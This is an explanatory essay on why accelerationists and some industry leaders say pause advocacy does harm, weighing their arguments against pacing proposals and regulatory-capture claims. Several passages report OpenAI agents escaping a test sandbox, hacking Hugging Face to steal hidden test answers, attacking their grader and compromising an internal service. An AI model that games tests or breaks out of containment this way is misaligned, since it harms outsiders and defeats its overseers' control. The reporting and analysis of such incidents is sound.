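# Why accelerationists and some industry leaders say campaigning for an AI pause does harm

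## Who says that calling for an AI pause does harm, and what are they answering?

Pause advocacy is public campaigning to halt or markedly slow the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, whether or not a pause is ever enacted. Its best-known document is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. That same month, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market. Within days of the letter, several prominent technologists replied that a pause was a bad idea. Some of them, and some investors, have since argued that campaigning for one is itself harmful.

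The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit growth in the computing power used to train them. The signatories cited this statement and wrote "That point is now".

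The Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for a narrower pause than much of the commentary on it suggested. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the institute wanted neither a general halt to AI research nor a ban on systems already on the market, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, signed the open letter, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and, in time, more than 30,000 others also signed. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not. The six months ended in September 2023 without a pause, and the large companies were still building bigger models.

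### The four critics

Guillaume Verdon is a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and then founded Extropic, which designs chips for AI. Under the name "Beff Jezos" he also co-founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement whose followers hold that technology, above all AI, should progress as fast as possible. Forbes identified him as Beff Jezos in December 2023. Extropic's market grows as the world trains and runs more AI, so a pause would probably shrink it.

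Marc Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and later Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large holdings in AI start-ups. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 ends with a list of "patron saints" that includes Beff Jezos. Andreessen's firm gains if the companies it backs can grow without licences or delays.

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, but now disagrees with both about how dangerous AI is. In 2023 he was chief AI scientist at Meta. Meta had a large stake in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so a rule against publishing weights would have hurt it more than OpenAI. LeCun has since left to start AMI Labs, which is looking for an alternative to the language models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. He now has a business reason to think poorly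 of those models, but he held that view long before he started the company.

Andrew Ng co-founded the research group Google Brain and the teaching platform Coursera. He runs DeepLearning.AI, which sells courses in AI, and a fund that starts AI companies. Public fear of AI could drive away students, and limits on models could take away the tools his start-ups build on.

These interests justify checking the arguments but not rejecting them. The people who want AI to slow down also have money at stake. Dario Amodei, who has become the most prominent of them, is chief executive of Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

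The four also disagree about how much to regulate AI. LeCun and Ng, who made their case against the letter together in a webcast in April 2023, accept regulation of products. They are content for a regulator to test a car or medical device that contains AI, but they object to limits on research and on training models as such. Andreessen and the e/acc movement want far less regulation. In an essay of June 2023, Andreessen wrote that large companies and start-ups should be free to build AI as fast and as aggressively as they can. Verdon would oppose most AI law, including much that LeCun and Ng could accept.

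### Harm from a pause and harm from campaigning for one

"Calling for a pause does harm" can mean that a pause itself might do harm, for example by delaying a medical treatment or letting a rival state catch up. It can also mean that the campaign might do harm even if it fails, for example by frightening people or pushing legislators into some other bad law. A critic who makes the first claim has to estimate what AI would have delivered in the lost months and weigh that against whatever safety the delay would have added. The second claim requires evidence of what people did because of the campaign.

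Andreessen's argument is about the effects of a pause itself. He writes in the manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", arguing that AI would have prevented those deaths. Ng complains that talk of human extinction puts students off the field, which would be a harm caused by campaigning. It could happen even if no laboratory paused its work, and none did after the 2023 letter.

Critics often argue that a pause would do harm and then conclude that campaigning for one does harm. Andreessen does this within one document. He argues that slowing AI would cause deaths, then describes "existential risk" as one of the names of a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology, as though the campaigners were already responsible for those deaths.

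LeCun made a similar argument in a November 2026 post on X, reported in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026). He accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers "so that open models would be made illegal", and compared this to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic. In that comparison the damage comes from a ban, but Amodei's warnings have not led to one, and Anthropic denies that it ever sought one.

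The step from one claim to the other is not always a fallacy. A campaign that makes a harmful pause more likely is responsible for part of the expected harm. If *H* is the net harm that a pause would do, Δ*p* the amount by which the campaign raises the chance of one, and *C* the harm that the campaign does whatever happens, then:

expected harm of the campaign = Δ*p* × *H* + *C*

If a campaign raises the chance of a pause by one percentage point, its expected harm is a hundredth of the pause's net harm, *H*, plus *C*, the harm done by the campaigning itself. If the pause would have prevented a disaster, *H* is negative and the first term counts in the campaign's favour. The critics have written mostly about *H*. They seldom estimate Δ*p*, the change in the chance of a pause, and the fate of the 2023 letter gives no reason to think it was large. If a campaign fails to bring about a pause,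 the only harm it does is *C*.

### From a pause to pacing

The critics gained a new opponent on September 12, 2026, when Amodei (2026) asked the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve its models more slowly. The "frontier" means the most capable models at a given time and those close to them.

Amodei gave two reasons. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The agents also tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved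 no better could take over much of the internet.

He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they could check its promises. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments where competition law prevents this. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

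Amodei still sides with the critics of the 2023 letter. He wrote that the idea of a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. In his view, the models of 2023 could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone, and studying them for signs of danger was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The signatories did have a plan for the six months, but Amodei's objection is that they could have learned little from such weak models. He disagrees with the critics about 2026, because he thinks an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

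The support came within hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk, who now heads the AI company SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Early in the afternoon Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the direction was correct and that the details needed working through. Musk had also signed the 2023 letter, which Berkowitz overlooks in saying that he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

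Endorsing a direction is easy, and some industry leaders dissented from the start. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued against slowing at all. Altman qualified what he had agreed to, saying that progress would still be rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be" because safety work and monitoring have real costs.

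In a second essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He then outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing, under which regulators would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety.

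Several outlets reported the same day that Anthropic had delayed its next Claude model, which had not yet begun training. ABC News reported that Anthropic moved pretraining, the initial stage of building a model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January. He called six weeks "substantial" in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

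Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the company will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, so investors did not seem alarmed.

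OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, asked laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each one. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure.

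The plan has large gaps. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. They did report that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment.

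Pacing differs from the pause that the 2023 signatories wanted, in which every laboratory would stop at the same line for a minimum period, whatever the state of its safety work. With pacing, which Amodei and Altman want, training would continue, with delays for models whose safeguards are not ready. The two can look alike to a company that has to wait, and OpenAI's halt in September was a pause, though only at one company. But pacing would start from a very fast rate of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year before. Anthropic could give up much of that acceleration and still improve its models faster than it did in 2025.

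For this reason, pacing does not satisfy people who think the danger is severe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls even the standard that Anthropic holds up to the industry "woefully inadequate". Senator Bernie Sanders wants an actual pause that would make the most advanced AI illegal.

The critics attack pacing as well as pausing. LeCun, who had rejected the premise of the 2023 letter, called Amodei "deluded" in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. According to the summary in Constantin (2026), *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, he blamed the rogue agents on leaky test environments. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, spent the day of Amodei's first essay warning that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. That night he dared Anthropic and OpenAI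 to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by large companies to shape the rules in their own favour.

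## Why do the critics think the alarm itself does damage?

LeCun and Ng made their case in an online talk on 7 April 2023, about two weeks after the pause letter appeared. Andreessen made an argument about moral panics that June, and Verdon has based one on physics. All four say that alarm about AI is harmful as well as mistaken, but many of the harms they describe would come only from an actual pause.

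### LeCun and Ng against the 2023 letter

LeCun said the proposal smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism", or hostility to knowledge, and compared it with resistance to the printing press. The Catholic Church feared that printing would destroy society, and LeCun granted that it led to religious wars for a couple of centuries. But printing also spread science and democratic ideas, while the Ottoman Empire, which blocked the press, became an intellectual backwater.

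The Ottoman example is a reason to fear a long ban. The Ottomans did not license a press for books in Arabic script until the 1720s, more than 250 years after Gutenberg, while the signatories of the 2023 open letter wanted a pause of six months. The harm in this comparison comes from the ban itself, as it does in his 2026 version.

LeCun's rule that governments should regulate products and leave research alone does little to protect OpenAI. Later in the same talk, he said the company was no longer doing research. He called its work on GPT-4 "product development" and left open whether anyone should stop that. The rule protects a university laboratory much better than it protects the companies the signatories had in mind.

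LeCun's best-known objection is that nobody can design seatbelts for a car that does not exist. He expected machines to match human intelligence within a few decades, but thought it premature to discuss how to make them safe when nobody had a blueprint for one. Ng added that a six-month pause means little if such machines are 30 to 50 years away. That argument depends on the forecast, since six months is one per cent of 50 years but a sixth of three years.

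The forecast looks much weaker now. Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

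Other researchers expect less. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering behind large AI systems, without becoming "dramatically different in nature". LeCun still thinks language models will never reach humanlike intelligence, according to Fortune (2026), but he now makes an exception for mathematics and software development. In all other fields, he said in Seoul in October, AI merely replays what people already know, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. The exception is a big one because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software.

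Ng also called warnings of doom a form of hype. A week after the talk, he wrote in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (Ng, 2023) that stoking fears of speculative risks does more harm than good, because it distracts from present problems such as bias and lost jobs and misleads people into overestimating what AI can do. Campaigning for a pause could do both harms even if no pause followed. But whether the alarmed overestimated AI depends on AI's later progress, and a reader who planned in 2023 around Ng's estimate of 30 to 50 years would probably have underestimated it.

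### The agents that left their test environment

Some supporters of the pause letter compared it with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on containment rules for recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms). Ng rejected the comparison. He thought the biologists' precautions were justified because an engineered virus could escape and infect people, but he saw no "realistic risk of AI escape". He said a machine would have to outsmart billions of people, which he considered implausible for decades or perhaps centuries.

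In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known software flaws. It had loosened their safeguards to see their full ability and ran them in a sandbox meant to be sealed off from the internet. According to *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an agent found an unexpected way out and broke into Hugging Face to get the hidden answers to the test. Hugging Face said the intruder reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets.

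In this case, a laboratory lost control of what it was studying and harmed an outsider, which is the kind of accident the Asilomar rules were meant to prevent. It was still far from the escape Ng had in mind, since the agents did not outsmart humanity or spread like a virus.

LeCun said in October that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents. Constantin quotes him as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

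He is right about the sandbox. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the agent had cheated on a task OpenAI gave it, rather than gone rogue. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought OpenAI had neither contained nor monitored it well. OpenAI's technical report lists earlier signs of trouble. In May the company's agents began communicating with one another through an internal service, and in early July they compromised that service and caused an outage.

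The claim that the agents did exactly as asked is harder to accept. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, said that laboratories had run such tests for years, but that the models were now powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems. A leaky sandbox around GPT-4 would have mattered much less.

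The incident also counts against regulating only products. OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a research model used only internally, so a regulator who waited for a product would have had nothing to inspect. And if laboratories do not understand basic security, as LeCun says, that sounds like a reason for them to slow down until they do. LeCun could answer that better sandboxes would be less of a burden than slower research, and for this incident he may well be right. It is less clear that sandboxes will keep containing agents as the agents get better at finding flaws.

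### Moral panic and machines that are not alive

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, argues that every important new technology, from electric light to the internet, has set off a moral panic, a "social contagion" that convinces people the technology will destroy society. He concedes that the concern behind a panic may be legitimate, but argues that panic inflates it until people find it harder to deal with serious concerns. By this argument, campaigning for a pause would do harm even if no pause followed.

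As evidence, Andreessen points to the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old scares about new technology. In marginal notes on his essay, the writer Alan Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, where they appear in the archive. The question is fair because a collection of false alarms can't show how often alarms are false.

The word "panic" also doesn't quite fit the people raising the alarm in 2026. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) writes that it would be nice, but wrong, to dismiss the prospect of imminent superintelligence as the ramblings of charlatans, partly because AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take it seriously. They may still be mistaken about how quickly it will arrive.

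Andreessen's second argument is that fear of killer AI is a category error. He writes that AI "doesn't have goals, it doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive", and that it won't come alive any more than a toaster will. LeCun made a subtler version of the argument in the 2023 talk. He said that humans want to dominate because they evolved as a social species, and that AI will have no such drive unless someone builds it in. He also thought that people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would very probably give it good objectives.

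The usual reply is that an AI need not be alive or lust for power to be dangerous. A chess program is not alive, but it will take your queen if that helps it win. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Geoffrey Hinton's version of this argument, in which an AI given a harmless goal may derive subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people. Hinton said the main concern of these systems at present is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", not human well-being.

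The July incident is a small example. Nobody gave the agents the goal of attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI describes their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. It says reward hacking, or scoring well by a route the designers did not intend, is a common problem in training and evaluation. So clever people do fairly often fail to specify good objectives. Andreessen had complained that the pessimists offered no testable hypothesis, but they had long predicted that capable systems would pursue goals by means their makers did not want. This has now happened, though nothing close to extinction has.

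Even if Andreessen were right that AI cannot have goals, that would prove only that the campaigners are wrong. To show that the alarm does harm, he would also have to show that people suffer from it or act on it.

### Hyperstition

Verdon's more direct argument against campaigning is that fearful predictions help bring about what they describe. He calls this "hyperstition", a term for a belief that makes itself true, which comes from the philosopher Nick Land's circle in the 1990s. In a mid-2026 interview for the podcast Manifold, he said that brains predict the world and then steer it towards their predictions, an idea he takes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In his view, people obsessed with AI doom are therefore more likely to cause it.

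He gives two concrete examples. Scientists who worry about terrible viruses may start exploring how to make them, and a virus may leak. People who threaten to unplug machines and bomb data centres may give a future AI that cares about its own survival a reason to fight them.

The Hugging Face incident fits this pattern quite well. OpenAI ran the test to measure a danger, loosened the safeguards to measure it properly, and caused a real attack as a result. But the models already had the ability to carry out the attack, and without a test OpenAI would have learned this later, possibly from its customers.

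Some predictions do fulfil themselves. If enough people expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. But predicting a flood does not cause one, and it may lead people to build a dyke. Verdon would have to show that warnings about AI are more like predictions of a bank failure, and he cannot do that with a general theory of how brains work.

He offers the best historical case himself when he credits the "doomers" with having spawned the current AI boom. He says they described human-level AI so vividly that the heads of laboratories saw an enormously valuable product in it and used the ideology to recruit very clever people. If this is true, the alarm has sped AI up, which ought to trouble a campaigner but is hardly damage by an accelerationist's standards.

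### The argument from physics

Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a post Verdon wrote as Beff Jezos: "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us." The joke has an argument behind it, roughly as follows.

Anything that lives has to capture free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. In the standard formula, *F* = *U* − *TS*, where *U* is internal energy, *T* temperature and *S* entropy, a measure of disorder. Living things that predict their surroundings better capture more free energy and last longer, so over time selection favours intelligence. Verdon applies this to civilisations, and measures their progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks them by the energy they use. In the astronomer Carl Sagan's version, a civilisation that uses *P* watts scores

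*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10

Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which puts it at about 0.73 on the Kardashev scale, a measure of how much power a civilization uses. It would need ten billion times as much power to gain a full point. Verdon, whose slogan is "accelerate or die", thinks that only far more intelligence, most of it artificial, can take us up the scale, and that societies that hold back will fade away.

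Much of the description is reasonable, but the second law of thermodynamics does not favour AI, and a pause would not violate any law of physics. The second law holds that the entropy of an isolated system never falls, which applies equally to planets with and without life.

The larger gap is between what is and what ought to be. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that we can't work out what we should do from facts alone, because we also need a premise about what is valuable. Verdon's premise is that lasting longer and capturing more energy is good. He argues that pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of whether a creature will survive, so it is better to aim at survival itself. That explains why we evolved to feel pain, but not why survival should matter to us more than pain does.

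Verdon does not seem to fully believe the premise either. In the same interview he imagines a world government that controls everyone through a single AI, and says he "would rather die than let that outcome happen". He predicts that the regime would stagnate and that an asteroid might eventually wipe it out, but he clearly hates it for what it would do to people long before then. He also says that suffering is not an objective thing in physics, yet asks us not to cause it unnecessarily.

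Even if persistence is what counts, caution might still be the better policy. The physicist Steve Hsu, who hosts Manifold, suggested to Verdon that the worried would accept plenty of risk as long as the chance of losing humanity stayed as low as possible. Verdon replied that this is impossible, because breakthroughs come from the same extremes as disasters. He compared accelerationists to investors who take calculated risks and watch their wealth compound. But suppose an investor repeatedly stakes everything on a bet with a 90 per cent chance of doubling the money and a 10 per cent chance of losing it all. Although each bet has an excellent expected return, after 20 of them the investor has an 88 per cent chance of being broke.

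If the physics argument worked, it would show that a pause does harm, but it has little to do with campaigning for one. It is also in tension with Verdon's claim that nobody has the power to stop progress, because if that were true, pause advocates could do little damage by trying.

### The cost of delay

Some critics argue, without appealing to thermodynamics, that delay does harm. Ng said in 2023 that pausing would do a lot of harm because a model better than GPT-4 would help a great many people, for instance in education and health care. Andreessen calls the development and spread of AI "a moral obligation". *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, bases its case on the faster medical progress and much greater prosperity that billions of people alive today would get.

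The net harm of a pause, *H*, can be written as

*H* = *b* × *t* − *r* × *L*

where *b* is the benefit that AI would have brought each year, *t* the length of the delay in years, *r* the amount by which the delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI would soon prevent one in ten of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a six-month delay would result in 3 million more deaths. But a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill more than 8 billion people, so the delay would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of one by more than about 0.04 percentage points. The critics have a stronger case when they dispute *r*, the amount by which a delay would lower that chance. Ng thought that a six-month pause in 2023 would do little good, and if *r* is zero, any delay is a net loss.

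The critics also fear that a six-month pause would not end after six months. Verdon warns against "killing AI in the womb", and Hsu helped him spell out how a pause could become permanent. They argue that to stop everyone, a government would have to control computing power everywhere, down to the "person in a basement", and that such power attracts people who want to keep it. The benefits of AI would then be lost for good, probably along with a lot of freedom.

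At least one research pause has ended. Biologists voluntarily stopped some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and resumed them under containment rules after the Asilomar conference. But they were a small community, and ending their pause did not require dismantling a world government. An AI pause that ends only when developers can show that their models are safe could last much longer, because there is no agreed standard for showing this.

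Pacing partly avoids this problem. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks halting AI and resuming later in a worse position looks like a blunder, whereas pacing lets a society speed up when it is comfortable and slow down when it is not. He adds that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice.

Accelerationists can also have reason to support pacing. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the argument as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", after a military saying about not rushing. An accelerationist can agree if accidents delay development more than precautions do. OpenAI's halt in September, after an agent escaped, is some evidence that they can, since the company lost time anyway and could not choose when. A worse accident might lead to the lasting ban that Verdon fears. But pacing speeds up development only if developers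 use the time to fix something, because six idle weeks would not prevent accidents.

Verdon says some regulation might be acceptable one day, but he wants none "until we figure out" how the technology really works. Many people who want a pause also give our limited understanding of the technology as their reason.

### Has the campaigning hurt anyone?

The critics mostly offer anecdotes about young people as evidence that the alarm itself does harm, whether or not a pause follows. LeCun told Axios that a "small proportion" of high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will take their jobs and cause human extinction (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). Ng wrote that the pessimists' story "discourages individuals". Verdon says he often hears from former doomers who were very depressed until they found e/acc, and that some of them started companies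 instead of joining a safety lab.

Some of this is probably true. Telling teenagers that they may not live to grow up is bound to upset some of them. But LeCun gave no figures, and people who write to thank Verdon are not a representative sample. The students LeCun describes are also worried about jobs, which has little to do with a pause, and he blames much of the exaggeration on company chiefs with products to sell. The distress is also needless harm only if the warning is false or exaggerated.

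Ng's claim about distraction depends on people caring less about bias or lost jobs after they hear about extinction, and he offered no evidence that they do. There is also little sign that the alarm has scared off investors, since Anthropic raised a large amount in November while its chief executive was warning of danger.

Verdon's own account suggests that the damage has been limited so far. He sees the contest over public opinion as a "memetic war for real estate in people's minds", which matters to him because he thinks policy follows opinion. He started e/acc partly to stop the pessimists from bringing about heavy regulation, and in mid-2026 he thought his side had won, "at least for now".

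## Does pause advocacy help large companies capture regulation?

A campaign that fails to win a pause may still lead to a law. The critics fear that the largest AI companies would shape that law to suit themselves, which is called regulatory capture. This harm would be part of *C*, the harm that campaigning does even if nobody pauses.

Critics argue that pause campaigns unintentionally help large companies shape regulation by creating public pressure for it. In their account, campaigners persuade the public that AI is dangerous, and legislators want to respond. Legislators know little about the technology, so they ask people who do, many of whom work for the large companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that these advisers are "not disinterested". They recommend audits, licences and paperwork that their employers can easily afford or already have in place. Small companies can't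 afford them and some developers of open-weight models can't comply at all, so both drop out.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The theory comes from the economist Bruce Yandle. While reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, he found that companies did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared losing them.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle uses laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays to explain how groups with different motives can support the same regulation. Baptists support the laws on principle, and bootleggers support them because their legal competitors have to shut, so the two groups never need to meet. Yandle thought such alliances do best when they address a real public concern, because a rule can then block competition while seeming only to serve the public.

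Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory to AI in his June 2023 essay. In his account, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money as part of "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from competition by start-ups and open source. He says the bootleggers tend to win, even when the Baptists are right about the danger.

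His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010. He writes that reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. The banks did grow, but some of that growth came before the law, as when JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual during the 2008 crisis. Airlines would have been a better example. The columnist Erick Erickson notes in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) that the Civil Aeronautics Board did not approve any new major airlines in 40 years.

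Yandle's comparison to bootleggers, who profit when the law closes their competitors' businesses, fits licensing much better than it fits a pause. The pause that the 2023 signatories wanted would have stopped work on models more powerful than GPT-4, which would have held back OpenAI and let weaker competitors catch up. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, was setting up an AI company at the time and had more to gain from a pause than Sam Altman did.

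Andreessen also suspects that many of the Baptists are bootleggers. He writes that anyone with a salary or grant "to foster AI panic" probably is one, and that professional safety researchers are "paid to be doomers". The suspicion has some basis, since compulsory audits would bring work to auditors. But earthquake researchers are paid too, and their pay isn't evidence that earthquakes are harmless. In his notes on the essay, Alan Jacobs followed one of Andreessen's links about people "paid to attack AI" to a Stanford project that had found many benefits in AI as well as some causes for concern.

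### The accusations of autumn 2023

In October 2023, Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He called that fear a weapon for lobbyists who want laws that would badly damage open source, according to TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*.

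In a post on 29 October, which DailyAI reproduced, LeCun wrote that Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He was replying to Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter. LeCun said that Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open AI research, though he did not accuse the three of profiting from this. He feared that a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would end up controlling people's "entire digital diet".

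Apart from market share, Verdon worries that if the state and a handful of approved companies hold all the strongest AI, nobody else will be able to resist them. Some supporters of regulation share a milder version of this worry. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) observes that proposals for governing AI rarely consider that the regulator might become the threat.

The critics had some evidence in 2023. In May, two months after the pause letter, Altman, the head of the leading company, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most capable models. His competitors would have needed licences too. But he also said that the rules should exempt smaller companies and open-source projects below a certain level of capability, and Congress did not create the agency.

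### Fixed costs and size thresholds

Capture of this kind depends on fixed costs, which are the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose that complying with a safety law costs $2 million a year. That is 20% of the budget of a start-up that spends $10 million, but 0.02% of the budget of a laboratory that spends $10 billion. The expense could easily put the start-up out of business but would hardly affect the laboratory.

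Now suppose that the law applies only to companies with budgets above a threshold *T*. If *c* is the cost of compliance, then:

highest possible burden = *c* / *T*

With a threshold of $500 million, the start-up pays nothing and no company pays more than 0.4% of its budget. The law is then a very small tax on large companies, and any effect it has on competition slightly favours small ones.

Many proposals set the threshold by the amount of computation used to train a model, but this can be a poor measure of a company's size. Computation keeps getting cheaper, and if its price halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $3 million in ten years. A fixed threshold will by then cover quite small companies. It can also catch a well-funded newcomer that trains a huge model before it has many customers. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* lists other ways to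 help small developers, including free compliance tools, grants and "sandboxes", where start-ups can try things out under supervision.

### California's two bills

California's legislature passed two AI safety bills with thresholds, both by State Senator Scott Wiener.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models that cost more than $100 million to build | Full duties for developers with revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
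| AI companies in favour | xAI, and Anthropic after amendments | Anthropic |
| Opponents | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress; three other business groups unless amended |
| Outcome | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it | Newsom signed it |

SB 1047 would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state's attorney general sue them. According to KQED, no existing model had cost $100 million, so the bill would not have applied to any start-up's current products. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and trade groups for Google and Meta nevertheless lobbied against it, arguing that it would stifle early-stage companies. Musk, Hinton and Bengio supported it.

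This is close to the opposite of what Ng and LeCun had predicted. Two of the three executives LeCun named run OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and both companies lobbied against the bill. Newsom's reasons for the veto also fit the capture theory poorly. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, a limit that protected start-ups, when smaller models might be just as dangerous.

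Anthropic is the exception. According to *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, the company "dithered" over an early version of the bill and came to favor it after amendments that, among other changes, dropped a proposed new regulatory agency. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to The Verge's report on the veto. A cynic could say that Anthropic waited until the bill required little more than the company was already doing.

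SB 53 requires less. Every developer that passes the computing threshold must report serious incidents to the state and publish a short report on each new model. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The bill also provides for a public computing cluster for researchers, which suggests that it wasn't meant to keep newcomers out.

*SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the concessions Wiener made to placate opponents. He raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the new threshold. Any industry capture in this case made the law weaker.

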